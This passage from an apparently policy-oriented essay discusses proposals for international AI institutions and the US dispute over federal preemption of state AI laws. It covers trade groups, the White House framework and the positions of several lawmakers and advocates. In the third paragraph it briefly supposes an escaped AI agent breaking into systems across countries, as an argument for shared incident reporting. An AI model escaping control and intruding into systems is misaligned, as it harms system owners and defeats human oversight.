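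Cihon and colleagues concluded that the design of a central institution matters more than centralisation itself, and that a badly designed one could be worse than none. They suggested monitoring whether existing institutions contradict each other, coordinate, and fill gaps without being told to. Six years later, those institutions have mostly not filled the gaps on their own. No international body can require a developer to hand over a frontier model for testing or to report an incident.

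Later authors have mostly moved away from proposing a single institution. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues divided the work among four possible bodies, responsible for scientific consensus, standards, access to AI and safety research. In *Global AI Governance: Barriers and Pathways Forward* (2024), Huw Roberts and colleagues argued for strengthening existing institutions because they thought rivalry between states made an ambitious new one unrealistic. Robert Trager's 2026 proposal, however, returns to a strong central standard-setter.

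While the United States rejects international control, several institutions are more realistic than a single central one. A central institution would have to either exclude the country where most leading developers are based or accept rules too weak to matter. A shared system may still be realistic for incident reporting, because the same escaped agent can break into systems in several countries, and sharing reports would help governments without requiring them to agree on how to regulate developers.

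### Interests and principles

Disputes about which level decides are often disputes about how strict the rules should be. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the June draft of the federal bill. The draft's frontier rules were close to those in the state laws it would have frozen. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

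The trade groups may sincerely want uniform rules. One test would be a strict federal law that replaced all the state ones, which a company that cares mainly about uniformity should welcome. The July version of the FRONTIER Act was close to such a law. According to Broadband Breakfast, the co-sponsor's office quoted nine organisations praising it, but CCIA, the trade association that campaigns for a single rulebook, was not among them. This doesn't show that CCIA opposed the bill, but it suggests that the industry also cares about the content of the rules.

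The White House also says it wants uniformity, but its March framework opposed a new federal body to regulate AI, according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026). The framework would take power from the states without giving much of it to a federal regulator, which makes sense if the aim is less regulation. The administration's position also rests on a principle, since it defends national authority against both the states and the UN.

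On the other side, EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argues on principle for state regulation. In *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025), he calls the states "laboratories of democracy" that can act when Congress does not. But he would accept a national standard that matched the strongest state protections, so he seems to care less about which level of government sets the rules than about how well they protect people.

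People give the best evidence of principle when they argue against their own interests. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican, opposed his own party's White House over state AI laws. He later beat a sitting senator in a primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5, according to Broadband Breakfast, so his opposition may have done him little political harm. He gave up more when he said that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, since those risks were a central subject of his own bill.

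Democrats in Congress will soon face a similar choice. Once in the majority, they will have to decide how much freedom their own law should leave states to regulate AI. Senator Brian Schatz, who introduced the GUARDRAILS Act, said that Congress had to get the technology right but that states "must not be penalized for acting in the public interest in the meantime".
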